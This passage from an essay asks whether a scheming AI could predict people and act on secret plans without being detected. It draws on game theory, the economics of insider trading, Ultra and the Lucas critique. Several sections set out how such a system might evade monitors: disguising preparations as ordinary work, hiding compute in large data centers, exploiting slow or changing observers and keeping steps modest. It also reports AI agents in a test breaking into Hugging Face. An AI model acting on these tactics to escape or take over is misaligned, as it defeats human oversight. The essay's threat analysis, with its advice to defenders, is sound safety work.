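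Predicting people clearly helped Cicero. But it predicted allies as well as rivals, and allies usually want others to know what to expect from them, so its record is only partly evidence about predicting people who want to be unpredictable.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A program can be far better than any human on average and still have a weakness that a poor player can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to amateurs. Its main trick was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo failed to detect in time. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games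 against a top program.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three ways to remove the weakness: training KataGo on examples of the trap, repeating the cycle of attack and retraining many times, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of these defenses stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

This is somewhat encouraging for people who might face a stronger AI. But the attackers found the weakness by playing a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. Developers can test their own models this way, but they might not be able to test one that had escaped and kept learning. People have blind spots too, and an AI that talked to millions of them would have many chances to find some.

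### Forecasting world events

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that games are a poor guide to how far AI can surpass people. Machines win at chess because people are slow at long calculations, but few real-world tasks depend on such speed. They think much of the error in forecasting is due to chance, and that people already forecast about as well as possible. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

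AI has improved quickly since then. When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched a benchmark in February, its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and it projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports. On September 5, an AI became the first to win one of Metaculus's seasonal cups, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among the hundreds of entrants.

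These results don't yet refute the forecast, because matching people isn't the same as outperforming them, and one cup result may be luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such tournaments as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. The questions also weren't all geopolitical, and teams of trained people with good tools would be harder to beat than most entrants.

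But the reasoning behind the forecast now looks weaker. If people were already near the limit, there would be little useful information left for a machine to find. Preseen's program read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's election board to answer one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for the pope's travel plans to answer another. Telling the Future estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. Nobody knows how much accuracy such research can add, and few people have had the time to find out.

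Skill can also greatly extend how far ahead a person can forecast. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, the best human forecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days away. AI has so far only matched that advantage.

AI forecasters have also made money. FutureSearch, the company whose system came fifth in the cup, made 6% between June and September on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. As with Soros's profits, luck may explain much of a result that extreme.

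### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The best recent evidence on AI persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The study measured how far a text conversation changed people's agreement with a UK policy position, on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a non-political chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and stood to win up to £1,000. When 43 of them came back after practicing against the AI, they were still 4.1 points behind it.

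The AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to have come from writing more and replying faster, rather than from understanding people better. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's minds more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

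These conversations don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people give up nothing when they change their opinion in a survey. In a further experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But the Knight essay had already objected to a similar test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity of their own accord. The objection is fair, so we still don't know whether AI can out-persuade people in this stronger sense.

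The effects also faded. In the conversations the researchers followed up on five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they no longer detected an effect on a new decision about donating. An AI that relied on people staying persuaded might have to keep talking to them.

### People who ignore the forecaster and people who resist

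Most people who are the subjects of questions in forecasting tournaments don't know or care what anyone has predicted. The pope, for example, doesn't plan his travels to prove a program on Metaculus wrong. Tournaments therefore test private forecasts about people who ignore the forecaster, and good results in them are little evidence that a forecaster could predict people who are trying to prove the forecast wrong.

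Hackenburg and colleagues' subjects weren't resisting either. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and they had no reason to think their partner was working against them. The researchers cite work in which labeling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, but learning that a message comes from an AI is different from learning that the AI is working against you.

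Opponents in poker and Stratego want to be unpredictable, but the rules limit their options. Niemeijer couldn't add pieces to the Stratego board, ask a friend to inspect the program or play by different rules. Machines have a strong record against opponents with a fixed set of moves and a good record of forecasting people who aren't opponents. Neither record covers opponents who can invent new moves, as people resisting an AI could.

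Prediction markets come slightly closer to the case where a prediction changes the behavior it predicts, because traders lose money to a better forecaster and so have a reason to respond. They can study the winner's bets, improve their own forecasts or stop trading. But they usually can't change the event being forecast, so a forecast that was right when the AI made it will normally still be right after they react.

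An AI planning to act would also need to know how people would respond to each action it might take. Forecasters call questions like "if this happens, how likely is that?" conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts at the institute think AI is still worse at conditional questions than the best human forecasters, and they expect it to improve gradually.

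Programs may be slow to improve at predicting how people would respond to different actions, because those predictions are hard to check. For ordinary questions, developers can train a forecasting program on past events as often as they like, giving it only the information available beforehand and comparing its answers with what happened. But past events show only how people responded to what someone actually did, so developers can't use them to check whether the program was right about the alternatives.

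## How acting on secret knowledge gives it away

A forecaster benefits from a secret forecast only by acting on it, and people who see her act may work out what she knows. How much they learn depends on what else could explain the action. Economists have studied this most closely in the stock market, where someone who knows that a share is underpriced must buy it to profit, which raises the price.

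### One informed trader among random orders

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market with three kinds of participant. An insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers set the price and take the other side of every trade. They see the total number of shares ordered, but not who ordered them.

Let v be the true value of the share, normally distributed around the starting price p₀ with standard deviation σᵥ. Let u be the noise traders' total order, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σᵤ. The insider learns v and orders x shares without knowing u. The market makers see only the combined order, x + u, and set the price p to their best estimate of v given that total.

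Suppose that the price rises by λ for every share ordered. The insider can expect to make (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is greatest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). But λ depends on how much of the total order the market makers think comes from her. Kyle proved that only one pair of linear rules fits together:

x = (σᵤ/σᵥ)(v − p₀)

p = p₀ + (σᵥ/2σᵤ)(x + u)

The insider's average profit is then σᵤσᵥ/2.

Suppose that σᵥ is $10 and σᵤ is 1,000 shares. The insider buys 100 shares for every dollar by which the share is underpriced, the price moves half a cent per share, and her profit averages $5,000. If the starting price is $100 and she knows the share is worth $110, she buys 1,000 shares, which raises the price to $105 on average, and she makes $5 on each. If she bought 2,000, she would push the price to $110 and make nothing.

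The market makers also learn about the share's value from the insider's trading. Once they have seen the total order, the variance of the value falls from 100 to 50, and the standard deviation falls from $10 to about $7.07. The variance halves because the insider's order varies exactly as much as the noise traders' order, so the market makers attribute half of any total to her.

More noise does not make the insider's secret any safer. If the noise traders' orders double in size, she uses the extra cover to double hers. She makes twice as much money, and the market makers still learn half of what she knows.

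An insider who cared more about secrecy could trade less. If she halved her orders, and the market makers knew and adjusted their prices, she would remove only 20% of the uncertainty instead of 50%, and her average profit would fall only from $5,000 to $4,000. Kyle leaves this option out because an insider who promised restraint would be tempted to break the promise. An AI system with a long-term plan might have a better reason to hold back, since it could lose much more than one day's profit if it were discovered.

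### Many small trades

The insider does better if she can trade throughout the day. Kyle found that if trading is continuous and the day's random orders still have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, her average profit doubles to $10,000, even though each share ordered now moves the price by a full cent. She buys her first shares before the price has risen much, and she can profit whenever random orders push the price away from what she knows the stock is worth.

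By the end of the day, however, her trades have revealed everything she knows. Information enters the price at a constant rate, so half of the uncertainty is gone by the middle of the day. At any moment her trades are tiny compared with the random ones, but the random trades tend to cancel out, while hers keep pushing the price toward the true value.

The same arithmetic applies outside markets. Suppose that an AI's secret work raises a data center's daily electricity use by a tenth of its usual standard deviation. The increase is too small to notice in one day, but over N days the average is 0.1√N standard errors above normal, which reaches 3 after 900 days. Detecting the work this way is slow, and it assumes that someone knows the normal level and that this level doesn't drift, which is doubtful for a growing data center.

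*Information and Learning in Markets* (Vives, 2009) reviews later versions of the model. In some, the insider misleads the market by trading against her own information for a while. Others have several insiders. If they all know the same thing, each has a reason to trade first, and the secret comes out faster. Copies of one AI system working toward a shared goal would not need to race each other.

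An action gives away a secret only to people who think there may be one. The market makers in Kyle's model know that there may be an insider and how good her information usually is. If they believed that every order was random, they would leave the price at $100 no matter how many shares she bought.

Finding out what others know can also be expensive. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, argued that prices cannot reveal everything if information costs money. If they did, nobody would pay for information that anyone could read from the price for free. But then prices would contain no information, and someone could profit by buying some. In their model, prices reveal just enough that informed traders, after paying for their information, do no better than anyone else. Here too, extra noise doesn't make prices less informative in the end,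 because it leads more traders to buy information. Watching an AI system for signs of a hidden plan also costs money, and people who assume that any such plan would come to light anyway have little reason to pay for monitoring.

### When using a secret destroys its value

In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed a general theory of how much a player should use secret knowledge. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) sets out their theory, in which two players play the same zero-sum game many times. The game is in one of two states. The state never changes, and only one player knows it. After each round, each player sees what the other did, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs.

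In one of Renault's examples, the two states are equally likely. The informed player chooses Top or Bottom, and his opponent chooses Left or Right. The table shows what the informed player wins.

| | State A: Left | State A: Right | State B: Left | State B: Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The obvious plan is to play Top in state A and Bottom in state B. He wins the first round half the time, because his opponent doesn't yet know which column to avoid. But she learns the state from his choice, so from then on she plays Right in state A and Left in state B, and he never wins again.

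If he ignores what he knows and tosses a coin between Top and Bottom, he wins a quarter of the time whatever she does, and he can keep this up forever. Over one round, using the secret earns twice as much as ignoring it. Over two rounds, the plans earn the same. Over 100 rounds, using the secret in the first round earns ½ in total, while ignoring it earns 25. He does slightly better by tossing a coin for 99 rounds and using the secret in the last, which earns 25.25.

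### Revealing everything, nothing or a part

Sometimes a player should use a secret freely. In another of Renault's examples, the informed player loses 1 at bottom-right in state A and at top-left in state B, and every other result is worth 0. If he plays Top in state A and Bottom in state B, he never loses. His opponent learns the state immediately, but she can't use this against him. If he ignored his information to protect it, she could make him lose a quarter of the time.

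In a third example, he should reveal part of what he knows.

| | A: Left | A: Middle | A: Right | B: Left | B: Middle | B: Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If his opponent learns the state, she plays Middle in A or Left in B, and he gets 0. If she learns nothing, she plays Right, and his winnings and losses average out to 0. Suppose instead that he picks a row at random, with a ¾ chance of Top in state A and a ¼ chance in state B, and plays that row in every round. If she sees Top, she can conclude only that state A is 75% likely. Left then gives him 3 on average, and Middle and Right each give him 1. The same holds for Bottom with the states reversed, so he gets at least 1 per round on average. With this partial information, Right is no longer safe for her, and she still can't reliably choose correctly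 between Left and Middle.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all such games. Let p be the probability of state A, and let u(p) be the most the informed player can guarantee per round if he ignores what he knows. In a long game, the value per round is (cav u)(p), where cav u is again the smallest concave function nowhere below u. In the coin-tossing example, u(p) = p(1 − p) is already concave, so in the long run he gains nothing per round from his secret.

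This is because his opponent has only a limited amount to learn. With two equally likely states, the probability she assigns to state A can change by at most 1/(2√T) per round on average over T rounds, or half a percentage point when T is 10,000. So in a long game, he has to play almost every round nearly as he would if he knew no more than she does.

An AI system could in principle calculate how much of its secret knowledge to reveal by acting on it. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) studied how to compute the best strategies in games of this kind. But the system would first have to know the payoffs and the list of possible secrets. An opponent would need the same information to be sure of holding the informed player to the game's value.

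The theorem is also about the long run. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extended part of it to games scored by something other than the average payoff, as long as no finite number of rounds can affect the score. This condition excludes any contest that a single move can settle. In games that meet it, the informed player can still guarantee himself (cav u)(p), but his opponent may no longer be able to stop him from getting more.

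### Ultra and its cover stories

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read many of the messages that German forces had enciphered on the Enigma machine. The Allies called this intelligence Ultra. Every use of Ultra put later uses at risk, because it could show the Germans that their messages were being read, and they could then change their ciphers.

The British protected their codebreaking by giving the Germans another explanation for attacks. In the Mediterranean, when the British knew a supply convoy's route from decoded messages, they often sent a reconnaissance plane where the crews would see it, and attacked only afterwards. The crews then blamed the plane. These flights delayed the attacks and gave convoys some warning.

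The British also tried to avoid being too successful. After the battleship Bismarck sank in May 1941, Ultra revealed the positions of German supply ships in the Atlantic. The Admiralty decided to spare two of them, the Gedania and the Gonzenheim, because losing every ship might have made the Germans suspicious. British warships then came across both by chance, and the Germans lost them too. The German navy investigated and concluded that its ciphers were secure.

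Historians who have examined the records generally reject the popular story that Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry in November 1940 to protect Ultra.

The public knew little about the secret until 1974, which shows that people can act on secret knowledge for years without exposing it. But German confidence in Enigma also helped the British a good deal. The losses of June 1941 were strong evidence of a leak, and German investigators explained them away.

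### What happens to a trading strategy after publication

Researchers can also measure how quickly knowledge loses its value once other people have it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability*, examined 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict which shares would do better than others. They compared the returns from trading on each one in three periods: the years the original study covered, the time from then until publication, and the time after publication.

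Compared with the first period, returns were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third. A strategy that earned 10% a year in the original data would have earned 7.4% before publication and 4.2% after it. The first drop probably reflects patterns that were partly luck. Some traders may already have learned of the research, though, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of luck. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who read the studies and traded on them. As McLean told Fortune (2012) about an earlier draft, this trading moves prices closer to the shares' real value and makes the strategy less profitable.

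The size of the effect is uncertain. In a 2013 draft that covered 82 variables, McLean and Pontiff estimated the drop in returns at about 10% before publication and about 35% after it. By those figures, investors' trading could account for about 25 points of the drop instead of 32.

Even the later figures imply that about 40% of the original return survived publication. More of it survived among shares that are risky or expensive to trade, where people who know about an opportunity may not find it worth taking. Opponents of an AI system could likewise learn what it was doing and still decide that stopping it wasn't worthwhile.

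### Bets placed before a military raid

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* (2026), a soldier who had helped plan the raid had opened an account on the prediction market Polymarket around December 26. He allegedly made about 13 bets that US forces would enter Venezuela, Maduro would lose power, or related events would happen by the end of January. He staked about $33,034 and made a profit of about $409,881, or about $12 for every dollar staked, so traders had evidently thought these events unlikely.

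The soldier has pleaded not guilty. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) reports that a judge refused in October to dismiss the case and left for trial the question of whether the law behind some of the charges covers these bets. The trial is due to start on December 7.

If the allegations are true, this is a real, high-stakes example of Kyle's model. Anyone watching the market could see the bets, which pointed to a secret operation a week before it happened. But there is no public evidence that anyone in Venezuela noticed them, and the raid succeeded. A new account that bets a few thousand dollars at a time on an unlikely event looks much like any other gambler's account.

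The pattern was obvious once people knew what to look for. Two days after the raid, Fortune (2026) reported that the account had bet only on Maduro's departure and on war with Venezuela, and was less than a week old when US forces seized him. Polymarket's chief executive said the company had flagged the activity and reported it to the government, according to CBS News' *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to charges of gambling on Maduro raid* (2026). The soldier allegedly tried to have the account deleted on January 6, and prosecutors charged him in April.

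Other bets that spring raised similar suspicions. Golden, a reporter at the Associated Press, described new accounts that had made hundreds of thousands of dollars by betting that the United States and Iran would reach a ceasefire on April 7. Among many new accounts, some will win by luck, so these profits don't prove that the owners had inside knowledge. But on the day the AP first reported the bets, the White House warned its staff against trading on private information.

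Prosecutors say the soldier plans to argue that this kind of trading was common among military personnel, according to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*. If he is right, such trades may be revealing more government secrets than this one case suggests. It would also be harder to infer secrets from the markets if many of these bets came from people who had only heard rumors.

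### The Hugging Face intrusion

AI systems leave traces too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion within days, and OpenAI then traced it to its own agents. Outside investigators later reconstructed much of what the agents did from the messages and files the agents left behind.

This is encouraging for people who hope to catch an AI by its actions, since the agents could not break in without leaving records. However, the investigators worked out what had happened only after the agents had got in. The agents were not trying to take control of anything larger, so there was still time to contain them and learn from the intrusion. The case is also not a good test of how well a system could hide if it had long planned to avoid detection.

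### When being found out matters least

A leak does the least damage to someone who needs to act only once. In the game with Top and Bottom, a player with one round left should use his secret, because his opponent will have no chance to use what she learns. The soldier's knowledge would have been worthless in the market after January 3 anyway, and what he could lose now depends on the courts. The threat of a trial, which can deter a soldier, would not deter an AI system that expected to be beyond anyone's reach by the time people worked out what it had done.

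A decisive move usually takes preparation. An AI might first have to acquire money, computing power or access, and each step could reveal its plan while people still had time to respond. The AI would therefore do best to make its preparations look like ordinary work, so that only the last step was unmistakable. For the same reason, defenders learn more from watching the preparations than from waiting for an obvious attack.

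Background noise helps hide what an AI knows if the AI doesn't respond to the noise by acting on a larger scale. Kyle's insider always gives away half of what she knows because she trades more when there is more noise. If she kept to 100 shares per dollar while the random orders grew tenfold, she would give away only about 1%. Likewise, a system that needed a fixed amount of computing power could hide its use more easily in a very large data center than in a small one. People can reduce this cover by keeping better records. If Kyle's market makers could see who had placed each order, they would know the share's value as soon as the insider traded.

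An AI can use secret knowledge for longer when observers are slow to react. Suppose the player with the secret has 100 rounds, and his opponent takes ten rounds to react. He can toss a coin for 90 rounds and use the secret in the last ten, which earns 22.5 + 5 = 27.5, compared with 25.25 against an opponent who reacts at once. In real contests the delay could matter far more, because ten moves before the opponent reacts might be enough to win outright.

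Observers may also be replaced before they have seen enough to infer the secret. In *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, Waizmann (2022) studied an informed player who faces a series of short-lived opponents. He gains nothing from the turnover if they can see everything he has done, and Aumann and Maschler's result still holds. But if they see his past actions only imperfectly, he can sometimes do better than against a single lasting opponent. An organization that monitors an AI system with changing staff and incomplete logs would be in a similar position to these opponents with imperfect information.

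## Whether learned models of people hold up under unprecedented actions

To predict how people would respond to its plan, an AI system would have to learn from records of how they behaved when nobody was doing what the system planned to do. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that governments have a similar problem. Their forecasting models described how people had behaved under earlier policies, but people behave differently once they realize that the policy has changed. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

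### What the old models held fixed

The models that Lucas criticized had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, ε is random shocks and θ is a set of numbers describing behavior, such as how much of an extra dollar households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data. To evaluate a new policy, they changed x and left θ alone.

Lucas objected that θ summarizes people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. He therefore described policy as a rule, xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ), where λ sets the rule and η is random departures from it, and rewrote the model as

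yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ).

A new rule changes both what the government does and how people respond to any given government action. The old method captured only the first effect. Performative prediction, which Perdomo connects with the Lucas critique, usually assumes that the response function stays the same, but Lucas argued that it may change.

### Ten percent inflation

One of Lucas's examples concerns the belief, common at the time, that a country could buy higher output with higher inflation. In his model, each seller sees the price of her own product but not the general price level. If her price rises more than she expected, either customers want more of her product, in which case she should produce more, or all prices have risen, in which case she shouldn't. She can't tell which, so she assumes a bit of both and produces somewhat more. Across the whole economy,

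output above trend = βs(π − πᵉ), with s = τ²/(σ² + τ²).

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and β measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their own product has become more valuable. τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected.

Suppose β = 1 and σ = τ, so s is one half, and inflation has varied randomly around an average of 2%. Output was then 2% above trend in years with 6% inflation and 1% below trend in years with no inflation. An economist who plotted these data would find a straight line and predict that 10% inflation would keep output 4% above trend.

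The government then adopts steady 10% inflation. In the first year people still expect 2%, and output is 4% above trend, as the economist predicted. Once they expect 10%, π − πᵉ is zero and output returns to its trend, but inflation stays at 10%. If people always expect the previous year's rate, the government would need 18% inflation in the second year to repeat the gain, and 26% in the third.

If it were erratic instead, people would respond less to each surprise. If σ doubles, s falls from one half to one fifth, because sellers learn to blame most price rises on general inflation. Surprise inflation of 8 percentage points then raises output by only 1.6%.

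Past data can also make people's reactions look too weak. Economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit as if firms expected every credit to be permanent. Lucas considered a credit that firms knew would last about a year and then disappear for about five. By his calculation, it could raise investment roughly 4.5 times as much as the usual estimates implied, because firms would hurry to buy equipment before it ended. He expected the real difference to be somewhat smaller, since firms can't adjust at once.

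### Forecasting people who are being fooled

Lucas accepted that economic models made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters kept re-estimating the models, so their estimates followed the parameters θ as these drifted. But he argued that this success was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. The same caution applies to an AI that does well in forecasting tournaments.

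Lucas thought outsiders could predict people's responses only when both "share a common view of the nature of the shocks". A government can create this shared view by announcing a clear rule and keeping to it. He concluded that if policy makers want to forecast how citizens will respond, they "must take the latter into their confidence".

An AI system plotting against people has to keep its plans secret. Secrecy helps it predict them as long as they notice nothing, because they go on behaving as they did in the old data, like the sellers in the first year of high inflation. Secrecy stops helping once people notice that something has changed but don't know what. Lucas thought that his own theory couldn't forecast responses to policies that deliberately fooled people, since it wasn't clear what they would come to believe. New kinds of policy cause the same problem. He doubted that anyone could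 work out how firms had interpreted a tax credit introduced in 1962, because nobody had seen such a policy before.

### How much the critique has mattered

The critique's logic is hard to dispute, but economists have had trouble finding its effects in data. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence confirming the critique. The usual test checks for "super exogeneity", meaning that a relationship stays the same when the process behind the variables driving it changes. The demand for money in the United Kingdom passed this test, as did many other relationships.

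But the test may be too weak. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, applied it to a simulated economy and found that it could not detect the critique's effects in small samples.

In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (a 2002 working paper, published in a journal in 2005), Rudebusch asked how large the effects would be. He simulated economies in which people look ahead and know the central bank's rule for setting interest rates. After 30 years the bank switched to a new rule. The two rules differed about as much as those economists have estimated for the United States before and after about 1980. He then fitted a model without expectations to each half of the data and tested whether its estimated parameters had changed.

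When nothing has changed, the test still reports a change about 5% of the time. Across the versions with forward-looking people, it typically detected a change in about 6% of samples and never in more than 16%. The estimated numbers also barely moved, so the test's weakness doesn't fully explain the low detection rates. When Rudebusch more than doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45%.

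So a forecaster who ignored the critique might have forecast almost as well through several decades of actual policy changes. But Rudebusch left out changes in the central bank's inflation target. He called such a change an "obvious" case of the critique, and it is what makes the 10% policy fail. He also warned that a model that holds up under past policy changes may not suit a change outside historical experience. Lubik and Surico blamed weak tests for much of the missing evidence for the critique, and found that it did matter for the change in US monetary policy in the early 1980s.

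### Actions too small to change beliefs

*Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) examines when a forecaster can safely ignore the critique. In its model, the central bank occasionally switches between slow and fast growth of the money supply. The public can't see which policy is in force, so people infer it from money growth using Bayes' rule. A forecaster assumes that the slow policy will continue and predicts the effect of some extra money.

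Leeper and Zha measured the size of an intervention by

Z = (predicted effect on output or prices) / (usual standard deviation of such effects).

They call the intervention modest if Z is well within the range from −2 to 2. People have then seen nothing unusual for the slow policy, so they have little reason to change their beliefs. The table gives results for output after four years, with money growth averaging about 3% or 13% a year, depending on the policy. The last column is the error the forecaster makes by ignoring changes in belief. Both columns are in units of the same standard deviation.

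| Extra money, in standard deviations of the usual monthly shock | Z for output | Effect of changed beliefs on output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ⅔ every month for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| ⅓ every month for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 every month for 4 months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 |

The first and third interventions add up to the same total. In the third, people quickly become almost certain that policy has changed, but they return to their old belief when the shocks stop. The forecast for the fourth year is nearly right. In the first, no single month looks unusual, but the evidence accumulates, and the probability people give to the slow policy falls from 98% to 4%. Their changed behavior then cancels the whole predicted rise in output.

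The result depends on which alternative policies people have in mind. When Leeper and Zha made the two policies more alike, with money growth of 6.4% and 9.4%, the first intervention barely changed anyone's beliefs. Harrison (2014) applies the same standard to central banks' announcements about future interest rates. It treats estimates of an announcement's effects as reliable only if the announcement is unlikely to make people rethink how the bank sets policy.

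A takeover attempt would not be modest, because its effects would be far outside normal variation and meant to last. Life under the system's control would also differ from ordinary life much more than one monetary policy differs from another. People would have no reason to return to their old beliefs as they did after the four-month shock.

Individual preparations might be modest, however. Leeper and Zha found that many of the interventions the US Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest and still have effects large enough to matter. An AI system might likewise gain a good deal without making people reconsider what it was. But in their simulations, a long series of small steps changed beliefs the most. They add that their measure can mislead if people already doubt that the old policy is still in force. Incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion give people some reason to doubt that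 AI systems will stay within their limits.

### Language models as simulated subjects

An AI system would probably base its forecasts on much more than a few economic equations. Language models learn from an enormous record of what people have said and done, and researchers have tested whether these models can stand in for human subjects.

In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, although it tended to overestimate their size. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments whose results were unpublished and so could not have been in its training data. It did much worse on another set of very large studies that each compared many interventions.

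The unpublished results show that GPT-4 wasn't simply repeating memorized answers. But the experiments were new only in their details, which in Lucas's terms means that x changed and λ didn't. People read a short text and answered questions about it, as they had in thousands of earlier studies, and they had no reason to think anyone was using their answers against them.

Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in 2025, is a language model further trained on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people left out of its training data more accurately than specialized psychological models did. Its predictions also held up when the researchers changed the story around a task, changed the task's structure or moved to a new domain.

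Critics doubt that Centaur reasons about tasks as people do. In one test, it still predicted some choices well when researchers removed the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones. It may have been continuing patterns in each person's earlier answers, which would be of little use in a situation where people hadn't yet made any choices. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues also found that it could recall lists of 256 digits, while most people can recall about seven. A model can match human choices within the range of its data and still behave very differently from people outside that range.

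*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) is more recent and covers a narrower setting. It concludes that language models are suitable for estimating what would have happened under different conditions in online lending. The models also showed a human tendency to give socially acceptable answers. The paper recommends using simulated people in preliminary tests that help researchers design field experiments and surveys, which is much more cautious than relying on them for a plan that can be tried only once.

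*LLM Economist* (2025) simulates a population of 100 workers, all played by a small Llama 3 model, who decide how much to work under a tax system set by an artificial planner. The simulation reproduced the trade-off between equality and efficiency that economic theory predicts, and the planner's tax rates came close to those the theory recommends. This is weak evidence about real taxpayers, because a model trained on a lot of economics may produce textbook behavior. The simulated workers' skills also never change, and they adjust their hours immediately, whereas real people take time to find out what a new policy means. An AI system predicting their response would need to know how long that takes.

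### Why new conditions call for a causal model

A forecaster can predict well under familiar conditions by learning which events tend to occur together. Suppose inspectors usually search the northern data center on nights when its gate lights are on. The lights might attract the inspectors, or a manager might schedule the search and have the lights turned on for it. Both explanations fit the records equally well. But if an AI system itself turned on the lights, we should expect a search under the first explanation but not under the second.

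In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent needs a causal model, meaning a model of what affects what, to make good decisions under a wide range of such changes. If the agent always chooses the best action, whatever the change, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causes of everything that matters to its payoff. If its choices are only nearly the best, the reconstruction is approximate.

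The inspector example illustrates how the proof works. Suppose the agent must hide something in whichever center inspectors are less likely to search. With probability q, somebody turns on the lights at the northern center, and otherwise somebody sends the inspectors south. Let a be the probability that turning on the lights brings them north. They then go north with probability qa, so the agent should hide it in the north if qa is below one half and in the south if qa is above, switching at q = 1/(2a). If an observer sees the agent switch at q = 0.625, the agent must be acting as if a = 0.8. Richens and Everitt combined many tests of this kind to recover the whole causal model.

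The theorem gives a requirement for success under changed conditions, but doesn't show that an agent can meet it. The records of the lights and the searches would be the same whichever explanation was true, so more of them wouldn't help the agent tell which one is. The main theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the other things that determine its payoff. In this example, that means the inspectors don't react to where the agent hides its copy, so the theorem doesn't cover reflexive cases.

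Richens, Everitt and two colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to agents whose actions change their surroundings. They proved that an agent that can reach a wide range of goals requiring many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that the model must be more accurate if the goals take more steps. This time they assumed that the agent sees the complete state of the environment and that the environment follows fixed rules. An environment that includes people could meet those assumptions only if its state included what the people believe and suspect, which an AI system can't observe directly.

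### Motives, trials and adjustment

Lucas's own remedy was to learn what stays the same when policy changes. People want safety, money and the good opinion of others under any policy, so a forecaster who understood these motives could work out how people would respond to a new policy. For example, if a government announces a permanent rise in everyone's income, a theory of how people plan their spending gives a better forecast than the past relationship between income and spending.

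Economists followed his advice and built models on tastes and technology, which they hoped would be stable. But as Rudebusch points out, several of these models failed stability tests that simpler ones had passed. A language model may well capture much more about human motives than those models did, but behavior also depends on what people believe is happening. Two engineers who both want to protect their families may do opposite things if one attributes odd readings to a software fault and the other to an attack.

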